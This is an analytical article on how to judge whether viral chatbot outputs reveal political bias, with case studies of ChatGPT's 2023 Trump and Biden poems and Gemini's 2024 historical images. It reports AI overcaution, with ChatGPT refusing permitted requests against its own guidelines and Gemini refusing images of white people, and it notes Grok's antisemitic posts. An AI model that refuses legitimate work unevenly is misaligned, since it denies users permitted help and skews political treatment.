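# Single viral incidents read as proof of a chatbot's political ideology

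## What one chatbot answer can show about its politics

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer political questions for a very large public, and people have argued about these systems' politics almost since the first of them appeared. Much of the argument is about viral incidents, in which one chatbot output, or a short run of them, spreads widely as a screenshot or video and people read it as revealing the system's politics. In a famous incident in February 2024, Google's Gemini drew historical figures with their race altered.

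One of those pictures, taken alone, could have any of three explanations. The model may lean a certain way politically, Google may have wanted pictures like this, or something in the product may have gone wrong, such as a clumsy instruction or an untested setting. Other evidence can help distinguish them. If the model has a political leaning, similar outputs should turn up on other subjects. If Google wanted the picture, that is a fact about people at the company, and the evidence for it lies in what they wrote and said. If the product was faulty, the pictures should stop when someone repairs it.

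Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these products work. Here, "model" means the trained network, and "configuration" means everything else in the product: instructions, filters, hand-written rules, search tools and the code that connects them.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A developer first trains the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. Opinions that are common in the collection become more likely in the output, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training documents of three openly published models and sorted them by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every initial-training collection, by ratios between about 1.7 and 2.6. The models'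 stances on eight areas of policy correlated closely with the stances in the documents (0.88 on average), though this doesn't show what caused what. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested causation more directly by training an open model, Llama 2, further on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. They also found text matching state-coordinated media in 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in one open training collection.

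The next stage, post-training, shapes how a model answers, refuses and presents itself. Typically, people write good answers or rank competing ones, and developers then adjust the network towards what those people preferred. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after this stage. They described clashes between two countries and made each model choose which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of roughly 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from where their makers are based, though with so few models this could be luck. Bladon and Bent also concede that the untuned models may have had preferences that a forced choice failed to bring out.

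Ceron and colleagues found a different pattern in OLMo 3, the only model family for which they had data from every training stage. Its policy stances already had a direction before post-training, and post-training mostly strengthened them. Both findings can be true, since they come from different models and one concerns loyalties between countries while the other concerns policy on issues such as welfare and migration. It seems that either stage can produce a leaning. A leaning from post-training doesn't have to be deliberate. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) raises the possibility that the people rating answers follow the norms of their own culture or guess at what their employers would like.

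A chatbot's configuration includes its system prompt, which is text that the developer writes and the product places ahead of every conversation, usually without the user seeing it. It can contain plainly political instructions, and it may have more than one author. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and Singh, 2025) describes how the company that provides the model writes a base layer and other firms that build on the model add their own, not necessarily able to read what the others wrote. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025), in comments about Grok, that changing the system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model.

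Image generators often use prompt rewriting, in which software alters the user's request before it reaches the image model. A request for "a soldier" might become a paragraph specifying age, clothing, lighting and ethnicity. If the added details have a political slant, the picture will too, even though the user never typed those details and the image model may not have that slant itself.

A chatbot's answer can also reflect the politics of other text in its input. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and one that replies inside a social network may also receive the posts around the question. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 6.3 million articles published in 2025 by the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 sites that repeat Kremlin propaganda, and argues that this volume makes chatbots more likely to rely on them. In seven earlier audits,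 it had caught Claude citing the network to advance a falsehood only twice. Surrounding text can affect an answer more than the developer's instructions do. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) told models in the system prompt to answer as a left-wing or right-wing consultant, and most of them hardly changed their yes-or-no answers. When the researchers instead put four sample questions with politically slanted answers in the user's message, the answers shifted a good deal, particularly on economic questions and in larger, newer models.

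Filters may check the request or the draft answer and block it, replace it or send it to another model. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of its models, mentions automatic warnings that the company can add when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags a conversation. According to the same prompt, people who select the more powerful Claude Fable 5 will get answers from Opus 5 on some topics, so a user can't always be sure which model wrote the answer in a screenshot. A refusal may also originate outside the company. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between bias that models inherit from society and restrictions that Chinese regulation requires companies to impose.

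Finally, a chatbot's answer depends partly on chance. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A chatbot can therefore answer the same question differently twice in one afternoon. To account for this, Ceron and colleagues put each political statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

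### Leaning, intent and fault can coincide

One output can support more than one of the three readings. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the position of a model's creators, the behaviour they intend for it, and the behaviour it actually shows. The creators' position may differ from the behaviour they intend, as when progressive engineers sincerely try to build a neutral product. The model's actual behaviour may also differ from what they intended, because an instruction can have a very different effect from the one its author meant.

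Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 show that a chatbot's answer can result from a deliberate instruction and still be a fault the developer didn't intend. xAI had deliberately told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but that is different from telling it to praise Hitler. Such an instruction can also draw out something from training. A few lines about political correctness contain no antisemitic tropes, so the tropes probably came from the text the network learned from and the posts it was answering. PolitiFact likewise attributed the posts to Grok's training material and its instructions together.

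Developer intent is what the people who built or ran the system meant it to do, as shown by their instructions, statements and documents. A chatbot's answer can prompt a search for such evidence, but it is not itself evidence of that kind.

A stable leaning is a political tendency that recurs across topics, wordings, repeated runs and changes of system prompt. That is a demanding standard, and Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, show why it has to be. They gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic and a social axis, under 300 combinations of language, phrasing, answer format and other conditions. The spread of the resulting scores splits into two parts:

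$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

Here C is the model's score on one axis and s is one way of asking. The first part is how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The second is how much the average answer moves when the tester changes the prompt. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but phrasing, language and answer format all moved the scores considerably. A score near the centre may not reflect moderate views, because random answers also average out there in this design. A screenshot shows only one answer to one way of asking, so readers can't use it to estimate either part.

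### How screenshots get selected

People hold millions of conversations with chatbots and post almost none of them. They post the answers that surprised, amused or angered them, and the posts that spread are those that affect strangers the same way. A dull, balanced answer to the same question rarely spreads. The poster may also have tried several times, or cropped out an earlier message that set the answer up. A genuine screenshot therefore shows that a chatbot can give a particular answer, but it would look the same whether the chatbot gave that answer every time or only very rarely.

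A reader who finds nothing wrong with one answer has also learned very little about the model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a covert kind of bias, in which a model adds caveats for one side or examines one side's claims more harshly. Each answer is defensible on its own, and the pattern appears only across many answers.

People still argue from single chatbot answers. In November 2026 NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center, asked seven chatbots which of two election tactics was dirtier: a Democratic congresswoman's endorsement of the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, or Democrats' reported recruitment of a candidate in Alaska with the same name as the sitting Republican senator, Dan Sullivan. The resulting article, *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO* (Ruiz, 2026), named only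 one of the seven in its headline. According to *'Super Intelligence' Fails on Alaska Dirty Tricks* (Graham, 2026), Claude said that the question was a value judgment on which people disagree and that the Alaska story was an unproven allegation, but acknowledged that covert recruitment, if it happened, works by confusing voters. Claude also said the second Sullivan was on the ballot as a Republican, though by Graham's account the ballot listed no party for him. Graham, along with two of the organisation's staff, presented the exchange as an example of AI models' leftward tilt.

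Perhaps they do, but Anthropic's published instructions for Opus 5 would produce most of this answer whichever party was accused. Under those instructions, the model should be cautious about giving personal opinions on contested political topics and may decline to give a one-word verdict. It should also neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't check by searching, and the election was in November. If NewsBusters tested a different Claude model, its instructions may have been worded differently. Still, it is unusually well documented here that Anthropic intended the model to hold back opinions.

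A critic could fairly reply that holding back is itself partisan if Claude does it only when Democrats are in trouble. This is easy to test by running paired prompts, which are identical except for the political side named, many times and comparing the answers. Anthropic has run a similar but broader test on its models, and Fortune (2025) reported that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness.

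NewsBusters puts its questions to several chatbots, which is more than most viral screenshots offer. *Big Tech AI Dismisses BBC’s Hatchet-Job Editing of Trump Speech* also gives the wording of the question and the date on which NewsBusters asked six chatbots. The problem is that a headline can single out one answer. Two weeks before the Claude article, Ruiz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say ‘No’ to Photo ID*, reported asking six chatbots whether voters should have to show photo identification. Only ChatGPT said no, and the headline was about that answer. The five chatbots that did not say no are at least as important as evidence about chatbots in general.

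### Five questions to ask of an incident

Better evidence than the screenshot usually exists, or did at the time. These questions are a way of looking for it.

1. Does the output recur when someone repeats the request? If it comes back nearly every time, chance is not the explanation. If it comes back rarely, the product still has a problem, but "this is what the chatbot thinks" is no longer a good description of it. Developers often change the product within hours of an outcry, so the useful repetitions are the ones people recorded before the fix.

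2. Does it appear on other topics? A leaning should show up in places nobody was shouting about. The language of the request matters here as well. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and 24 political issues, and changing the language of the prompt influenced their stances more than any other method in the study.

3. Does it survive a change of system prompt? Outsiders can sometimes check this through a developer's programming interface, which usually leaves out the consumer product's instructions. Output that disappears without those instructions depended on them. Output that persists is better evidence about the model, though web searches and filters still need ruling out.

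4. Do documents or statements show what the developer wanted? Inference from outputs is weak on this point: *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes how hard it is to disentangle training data, supported languages and moderation policy from outside. Published prompts help, but they can be incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison found that Claude's published prompt omits blocks of text which the product adds for particular features. He also noticed that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was missing from the prompt history the company had made public.

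5. What changed after the fix? If deleting one sentence from a system prompt ends the behaviour, that sentence was necessary for it, though training may have contributed as well. If the developer has to retrain the model, the source was probably in the model. A new filter is the least informative repair, because it stops the output from reaching users and leaves whatever produced it in place.

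## ChatGPT's poems about Trump and Biden, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of January, people on Twitter were sharing a pair of screenshots in which it declined to write a poem admiring Donald Trump and then wrote one admiring Joe Biden, the president at the time. In one version, which Fox News credited to a Twitter user called Echo Chamber, ChatGPT wrote that it had no capacity for "opinions or feelings about any specific person", and then praised Biden warmly.

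The fact-checking site Snopes repeated the requests and confirmed the difference on 31 January. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports that Henry Brechter, managing editor of a site that rates news outlets for political bias, got the same result that day using a new account, so no earlier conversation could have influenced the answer.

The incident became famous a day later, when a tweet on the morning of 1 February included a request for a poem about Trump's "positive attributes". Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reports that the tweet drew 29 million views, but doesn't name the poster. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, replied, "It is a serious concern."

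Other people got mixed results. The Daily Beast reported that some commentators easily got a Trump poem by slightly rewording the request. On 3 February, Thapa (2023) published flattering verses about Trump, Vladimir Putin and several Indian politicians in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi*, and wrote that ChatGPT had fixed the problem. If so, the fix didn't reach everyone. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* describes another refusal in February, when ChatGPT offered instead to write a poem that "objectively describes" Trump's legacy. The College Fix's *ChatGPT or Chat SOS?* reports a refusal around March. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that ChatGPT still refused in mid-April but wrote a Trump poem in early May.

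Wording may partly explain why ChatGPT fulfilled Thapa's request but not the one from Brookings, but it can't be the whole explanation. Thapa seems to have asked for a poem "on" each leader, without asking for admiration. The request that failed for Brookings, "Write a poem about" followed by the president's name, was just as plain. Chance or an unannounced update could account for the rest.

ChatGPT also gave different reasons for refusing. It told Brechter that Trump was associated with "divisive and controversial actions or statements". It told the College Fix writer that it could not admire or criticise any political figure, and less than a minute later wrote five stanzas on Biden. In *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, a user posted a refusal that mentioned hate speech. ChatGPT generates its reasons the same way it generates poems, by producing text that plausibly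 comes next, so they are not reliable reports of a rule. The commentator Alexander Zubatov told Semafor that ChatGPT's disclaimers seemed "hard coded" by engineers, but their variety suggests otherwise, since a hand-written message would normally be the same each time.

### A slur to stop a bomb

On 5 February Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Free Beacon, posted a screenshot in which he asked ChatGPT whether using a racial slur would be morally permissible if it kept an atomic bomb from going off. ChatGPT answered that it never is, "even in a hypothetical scenario", according to Villarreal (2023), in *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning' that an AI chatbot won’t utter racist slurs*. Goforth reported in the Daily Dot that several similar screenshots spread, with millions of lives at stake. A year later people asked Google's Gemini much the same question, with misgendering in place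 of the slur.

Vice dismissed the exercise because no computer will ever be in a position to prevent a nuclear war by saying a slur. That is true, but extreme cases can still show whether a model treats a rule as absolute or weighs it against other things. Most people would consider the slur a far smaller evil than the explosion. ChatGPT's answer suggests that post-training had taught it to avoid slurs so strongly that this affected its answer to an ethics question, where it only had to say whether a person may use one.

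The answer is poor evidence of a political leaning because there is nothing to compare it with. A tester could keep the bomb and replace the slur with an act that offends conservatives more, such as burning the American flag. If ChatGPT forbade that too, it would be rigid about offensive acts in general. If it allowed the flag-burning, Sibarium's complaint would be much stronger. The puzzle is also built so that either answer makes a good screenshot. If ChatGPT had approved of the slur, other people would have posted that as proof of racism.

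One-word answers can also contradict each other, as the Brookings researchers showed. They told ChatGPT to consider only facts and reply "Support" or "Not support", then gave it a statement and its opposite in separate conversations. It replied "Not support" both to the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the claim that it would be bad policy. Someone who saw only one of these answers would think ChatGPT had a firm view.

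### How raters can produce a refusal nobody ordered

People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never created any rule or training to make ChatGPT avoid Trump. Its researchers had noticed that ChatGPT sometimes declined requests it should have answered, which they called "refusals", and they couldn't explain this one. Their account is plausible given how OpenAI trained its models.

OpenAI had tuned an earlier model on examples and rankings from people it calls labelers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's new AI model promises to be “more truthful and less toxic”*. In the usual version of this method, the developer uses the rankings to train a second network, which gives every answer a score. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to request x, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is modelled as:

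$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the probability is one half, and it rises towards one as A's lead grows. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Raters can see only a tiny share of possible requests, so the scores for the rest are extrapolations.

Semafor offers roughly the following account as one possible explanation. Raters may mark down abusive political writing, as they probably should, and much of what people write online about Trump is abusive, whether it supports or attacks him. A request that mentions Trump may then resemble the requests for which raters preferred a refusal, so the chatbot learns to refuse it. If Biden's name appears less often in abusive text, the chatbot still writes poems about him. This could happen even if nobody had rated a poem about either man.

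The raters' own politics could have the same effect. If many of them dislike Trump and give praise of him low ratings, the chatbot will learn to avoid such praise, even without instructions from the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast quoted by Brookings that the bias "I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters". A refusal caused by raters' dislike of Trump would be political in a way that one caused by an accidental association would not. The two would look identical in a screenshot, but it might be possible to distinguish them by examining the ratings.

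### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* on 16 February 2023. The company didn't mention the poems in the post, but conceded that many complaints about biased or objectionable outputs were valid and that ChatGPT was refusing some requests it shouldn't. OpenAI called any political biases that emerged from training "bugs, not features". It promised raters clearer instructions on bias and on "controversial figures and themes", and said it was working on releasing aggregate information about who the raters were.

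OpenAI also released part of its guidelines for raters. According to Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, they were dated July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December, after ChatGPT's launch. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules for answering culture war queries* includes the section on "culture war" topics. Under these guidelines, ChatGPT should not side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad. It should generally provide an argument for something when a user asks, unless the request is inflammatory or dangerous, defined as promoting things that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery. For example, it should supply an argument for using more fossil fuels "without qualifiers".

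ChatGPT had been refusing that request. The writer Alex Epstein tweeted a screenshot of a request for a ten-paragraph argument for fossil fuels, and Fox Business confirmed in February that ChatGPT would not write it. So one of the viral complaints was about ChatGPT doing the opposite of what OpenAI had instructed in writing. OpenAI may have added the example in December because of early complaints, but if so, ChatGPT was still refusing about two months later.

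The guidelines are less clear about poems. They also list "content attempting to influence the political process" as something ChatGPT shouldn't produce, and a rater could reasonably apply that to a poem praising a politician. Trump had declared his 2024 candidacy and Biden had not, so even a conscientious rater might have treated the two differently. OpenAI also released only a portion of the document, as CIO Dive noted, so the rest could contain a less neutral instruction.

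Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was blunter in March, telling The Information, "We made a mistake," in an interview quoted in Benzinga's *Musk Criticizes ChatGPT For Being 'Woke'*. He said that the system did not reflect the values OpenAI had intended and that the company had been too slow to respond. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to treat all sides equally, but Brockman admitted that this was hard to implement. By then, Musk was planning an "anti-woke" competitor.

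### What fifty repetitions would add

A better test of the poems, which takes little work, is to make each request 50 times, each in a new conversation, and count the refusals. The numbers below are invented and describe two imaginary chatbots.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the Trump poem | 41 of 50 (82%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Refuses the Biden poem | 4 of 50 (8%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
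| Difference | 74 points | 8 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 61 to 87 points | −11 to 27 points |
| Chance that one pair of requests looks like the viral one | 75% | 29% |

The interval comes from the usual approximation, where p is the refusal rate for each name and n is the number of runs:

$$(p_T - p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_T(1-p_T)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

Chatbot A clearly treats the two requests differently. Chatbot B refuses each about half the time, and its 8-point difference could easily be chance. But B will still refuse the Trump poem and write the Biden one in 29 percent of single pairs (0.60 × 0.48). A will do so in 75 percent, so it is only about 2.6 times as likely as B to produce such a pair of screenshots in one try. Someone who tries B ten times has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one. B will also refuse the Biden poem and write the Trump one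 about 21 percent of the time, so Biden's supporters could use the same chatbot to claim the opposite bias.

Techdirt's *Congressional Witness Claims ChatGPT Won’t Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan* describes a similar incident at a later House hearing. Greg Lukianoff of the free-speech group FIRE said that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem about why Jordan, the Republican chairman, was the best politician in the country. Seven minutes later, the senior Democrat, Stacey Plaskett, entered a ChatGPT poem praising Jordan into the record. Both accounts may well be accurate, but neither side had measured how often ChatGPT refused.

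Even fifty repetitions of each request would cover only two men, who differ in more than party. Trump was a former president whose supporters had stormed the Capitol, while Biden was in office. A user on OpenAI's forum suspected that ChatGPT would praise Ronald Reagan or Richard Nixon and that Trump was a special case. Testing that would require making the same request about a few dozen politicians from each party.

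### The five questions applied

Separate testers got the real refusal over about ten weeks, which is too often for a fluke, though none of them published a rate. ChatGPT also gave one-sided refusals on other topics. It gave the College Fix writer a poem for gun control but not one against it, and Fox News reported that it would write about Hunter Biden in the style of CNN but not of the New York Post. The Brookings researchers found more systematic evidence. ChatGPT consistently supported abortion rights, single-payer health care and higher taxes on high incomes, and rejected the opposite statements, giving the same answer in all three runs of each. Later studies, including OpenAI's own, measured that leaning more thoroughly. Some of the viral material was not reproduced, though. The Daily Mail had reported that ChatGPT defined "woman" through gender identity, but when Fox tried the question,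 ChatGPT began its definition with "an adult human female".

None of these testers changed the system prompt, and OpenAI didn't give outside programmers access to ChatGPT's model until March. The published checks therefore can't show whether the refusal came from the model or from another part of the product. The refusal was gone by May, but that doesn't settle the question, because Brookings could see only the new answer and not what OpenAI had done.

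There is more evidence about OpenAI's intent. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The College Fix in January that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained" ChatGPT towards left-wing ideology, but the article cites no document or inside account. OpenAI's denials are self-interested. Its guidelines are better evidence, because the company wrote them before the poems became a scandal and their fossil fuel example runs against the bias critics alleged. A milder accusation fits the evidence better. Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation argued in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) that OpenAI had "overcorrected" to avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racial slurs in 2016. OpenAI did want a cautious chatbot, and its caution probably affected one side more than the other.

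The critics were right that ChatGPT treated Trump and Biden unequally, and the Brookings results suggest that this was part of a wider leaning. The leaning most likely came from post-training, and there is little evidence that anyone at OpenAI ordered it.

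## Google Gemini's images of historical figures, February 2024

In early February 2024, Google gave its chatbot, then named Bard, the ability to make pictures of people. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). On 19 February an X user posted four pictures Gemini had made of women from Australia, America, Great Britain and Germany. All four showed women of colour, and the user wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge white people. *Google Gemini Diverse Prompt Injection*, a history of the resulting meme, reports that the post got over 21,000 likes in two days. On 20 February another user posted Gemini's response to a request for a picture of a pope. Soon people were sharing pictures of female popes, Black Vikings, Founding Fathers of several races, and Black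 and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms.

NPR (2024) reported that Gemini also refused many requests for images of white people. In one repeated test, it refused on the grounds that a picture of a white person would "reinforce harmful stereotypes", but drew people of other races when asked. This is a different problem from the historical errors because these requests specified a race, which a request for a Viking doesn't do.

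Jack Krawczyk, who led product management for Gemini, responded on 21 February that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here" (Fox Business, *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*). Google paused the feature on 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). By then, House Republicans had shared a New York Post cover about the pictures with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. The pictures were still remembered in July 2025, when President Trump cited them in an executive order.

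Nobody published a rate for these errors while the feature was running. Adi Robertson of The Verge asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February and got groups made up almost entirely of white men in white wigs, as a screenshot in the article shows. Google may already have been changing the product that day, or the result may have been chance. But many people got these errors, from many different requests, so they were probably common.

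### Google's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google wanted the feature to work for users worldwide, and people who ask for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may want to see more than one ethnicity. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

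Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, without allowing for requests where variety would obviously be wrong. This would explain the Vikings and the soldiers. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan's explanation for the Vikings is convincing, although "tuning" could mean retraining a model or writing an instruction. His explanation for the refusals is weaker. A trained network doesn't change while people use it, so if it became more cautious over time, someone at Google must have retrained it or changed the filters or instructions around it. Raghavan didn't describe any such change, or explain why Gemini refused requests for images of white people so much more than requests for images of others.

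Raghavan also wrote that the Gemini app is separate from Search, from Google's underlying models and from its other products, and that the image feature ran on a model called Imagen 2. Google had a commercial reason to keep Search out of the scandal, but outsiders agreed with its account of the models. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024), by Semafor's technology editor, located the problem in the "software guardrails" on top of the model. If that is right, the pictures are poor evidence of what Imagen 2 learned in training. They may still be good evidence of what Google wanted, since Google also wrote the guardrails.

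### The hidden diversity instruction

The most detailed account of those guardrails comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article in the newsletter Pirate Wires based on interviews with unnamed Google employees. They describe roughly the following process:

1. A user types a request such as "show me an auto mechanic", and Gemini recognises that it calls for a picture.
2. Gemini sends the request to a smaller language model, whose job is to rewrite it.
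3. The smaller model writes several more specific requests: an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
4. The image generator checks these requests against safety rules on matters such as self-harm, children and real people, and then draws the pictures.
5. It checks the finished pictures against the same rules and returns them to the user.

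The smaller model had learned from examples how to rewrite prompts. Google had generated these examples by giving another language model a "preamble" on diversity that ran to several pages. Engineers then tuned the smaller model on them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computation by training a small number of added weights and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. On this account, the rewriting model had learned to follow the instruction, so deleting a sentence from a system prompt would not have removed it. This would also make Raghavan's word "tuning" accurate.

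Such a system could produce a Black Viking. Neither "auto mechanic" nor "Viking" names a race, though only "Viking" mostly implies one. A rewriting model that has learned to add ethnicities wherever the user left them out will treat the two requests alike, unless its examples also taught it to consider the historical setting.

The evidence that Gemini rewrote prompts is good, though some of it is weak. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any Worse* relies on Gemini's statement, "after some prodding", that it had added words such as "diverse" and "South Asian" to a request for a leprechaun. Chatbots' descriptions of their own workings are not reliable, as ChatGPT's shifting reasons for refusing the Trump poem showed. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) cites hints of this rewriting in the text that Gemini displayed beside its pictures.

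Users found better evidence by adding "with a sign that says" to the end of a request. The sign in the picture sometimes displayed words they hadn't typed. A request for a historically accurate medieval English king produced a sign reading "black african". The most likely explanation is that software had added those words to the end of the request before the image generator received it.

The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* notes that nobody outside Google knew for certain whether Gemini rewrote users' prompts, though it considers the pictures strong hints. Platformer reported the rewriting as fact and advertised an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss the reasons for it. So the rewriting is close to certain. The claims about extra models and a long preamble depend on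 Solana's anonymous sources, and his article is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies.

OpenAI had used a similar technique since 2022. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a change that applied when a request described a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. In the company's internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Casey Newton of Platformer later noticed that DALL-E 3 also added gender and racial diversity to requests.

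Companies rewrite image requests partly because image generators reproduce the stereotypes in their training pictures. Asked for "a woman", an early version of Midjourney tended to produce a pouting, slightly sexualised portrait of a white person, according to a New York magazine column quoted in Platformer. Retraining on more varied pictures would address this more directly but is expensive, whereas rewriting the request is quick.

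### The same errors in other companies' models

At least two companies with cultures different from Google's produced similar pictures, which is evidence against the idea that Google's particular culture caused them. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Meta's image generator, Imagine, drew Black popes and a diverse group of Founding Fathers. It also drew a group of Asian women for the prompt "a group of people in American colonial times" and only women when asked for professional American football players.

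In *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) gave Adobe's Firefly the requests that had embarrassed Google, and it drew Black Vikings and Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany. Adobe had trained Firefly on different pictures from Google's, mostly stock images and licensed work, and Albergotti describes Adobe as a traditional company that was never a centre of employee activism. Adobe customers had complained about the same behaviour in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini scandal. One wanted an elderly white man for a comic and kept getting a mix of ethnicities.

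Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the cause more directly in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* by adding diversity instructions to other companies' models and measuring what changed. They first built a set of 756 test items, 600 about race and 156 about gender, each naming a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o proposed the events, then used passages from Wikipedia to label which races or genders had been present. Two people checked 130 of the items and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct.

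The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without an added instruction. One instruction asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups). The other was a clause about whether all individuals can have the role regardless of skin colour, race or gender. The program FairFace then classified every face into one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

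The main measure of excess diversity compares the number of groups in a picture with the number in the historical record:

$$\mathrm{FDD} = \text{average over images of } \frac{\text{groups shown} - \text{groups really present}}{\text{all possible groups}}$$

A picture of the Founding Fathers with white, Black and East Asian faces shows three groups when only one was present, so it scores (3 − 1)/7, or about 29 percent. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of the seven groups that the picture correctly shows or leaves out. This picture correctly shows white people and leaves out four other groups, so its accuracy is 5/7, or about 71 percent.

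DALL-E 3 scored as follows:

| DALL-E 3 | Accuracy, race | Excess diversity, race | Accuracy, gender | Excess diversity, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.90% | 18.98% | 78.36% | 5.22% |
| "Diverse groups" instruction | 56.63% | 28.44% | 71.68% | 21.33% |
| "Irrespective of" instruction | 56.39% | 31.01% | 69.72% | 21.13% |
| "Diverse groups" plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.55% | 14.95% | 77.50% | 8.50% |
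| "Irrespective of" plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.46% | 14.40% | 79.25% | 0.94% |

Wan and colleagues summarise the effect as a 181.66 percent increase in divergence from real historical diversity and an 11.03 percent fall in factual accuracy. The first figure averages four increases in DALL-E 3 alone, of about 50 and 63 percent for race and 309 and 305 percent for gender. The gender increases are so large mainly because the starting value was only about 5 percent. In the race items, which are closer to the Gemini scandal, the instructions made 54.7 percent of cases more diverse, and 63.8 percent of those, or about 35 percent of all race items, also became less accurate.

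Stable Diffusion's accuracy changed less. On race it fell from 63.70 percent to 60.79 and 58.56 percent under the two instructions, and on gender it hardly changed. The published results probably contain a copying mistake, because both models have identical scores, to two decimal places, on all four gender measures under the "diverse groups" instruction. The other instruction gave DALL-E 3 similar gender scores, so the general finding doesn't depend on the duplicated scores.

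The experiment shows that an instruction to diversify is enough to make a model draw history less accurately, whoever built the model. This is not very surprising, since a model that draws Founding Fathers "from diverse racial groups" is following the request. DALL-E 3 was also far from accurate without the instruction. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting may have contributed to that. If so, the comparison understates the effect of diversity instructions.

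The last two rows of the table show what happened when another language model looked up the historical facts and added them to the request. Accuracy on race rose above its original level, even with the diversity instruction still in place. So a company that wanted diverse images of mechanics and accurate images of Vikings could have come much closer to both without retraining its image generator. Wan and colleagues couldn't test Gemini because Google had switched the feature off, and their results don't explain why Google chose its instruction or launched without this kind of check.

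### How Google tested the feature

Solana's sources close to the project said the Gemini team knew about the problem before launch. They said colleagues had warned the team about "overdiversification", and that the team understood the diversity system made even ordinary results worse. One estimated that "probably half of our engineering hours" went into that system. If this is true, Google knew the errors were likely and accepted them.

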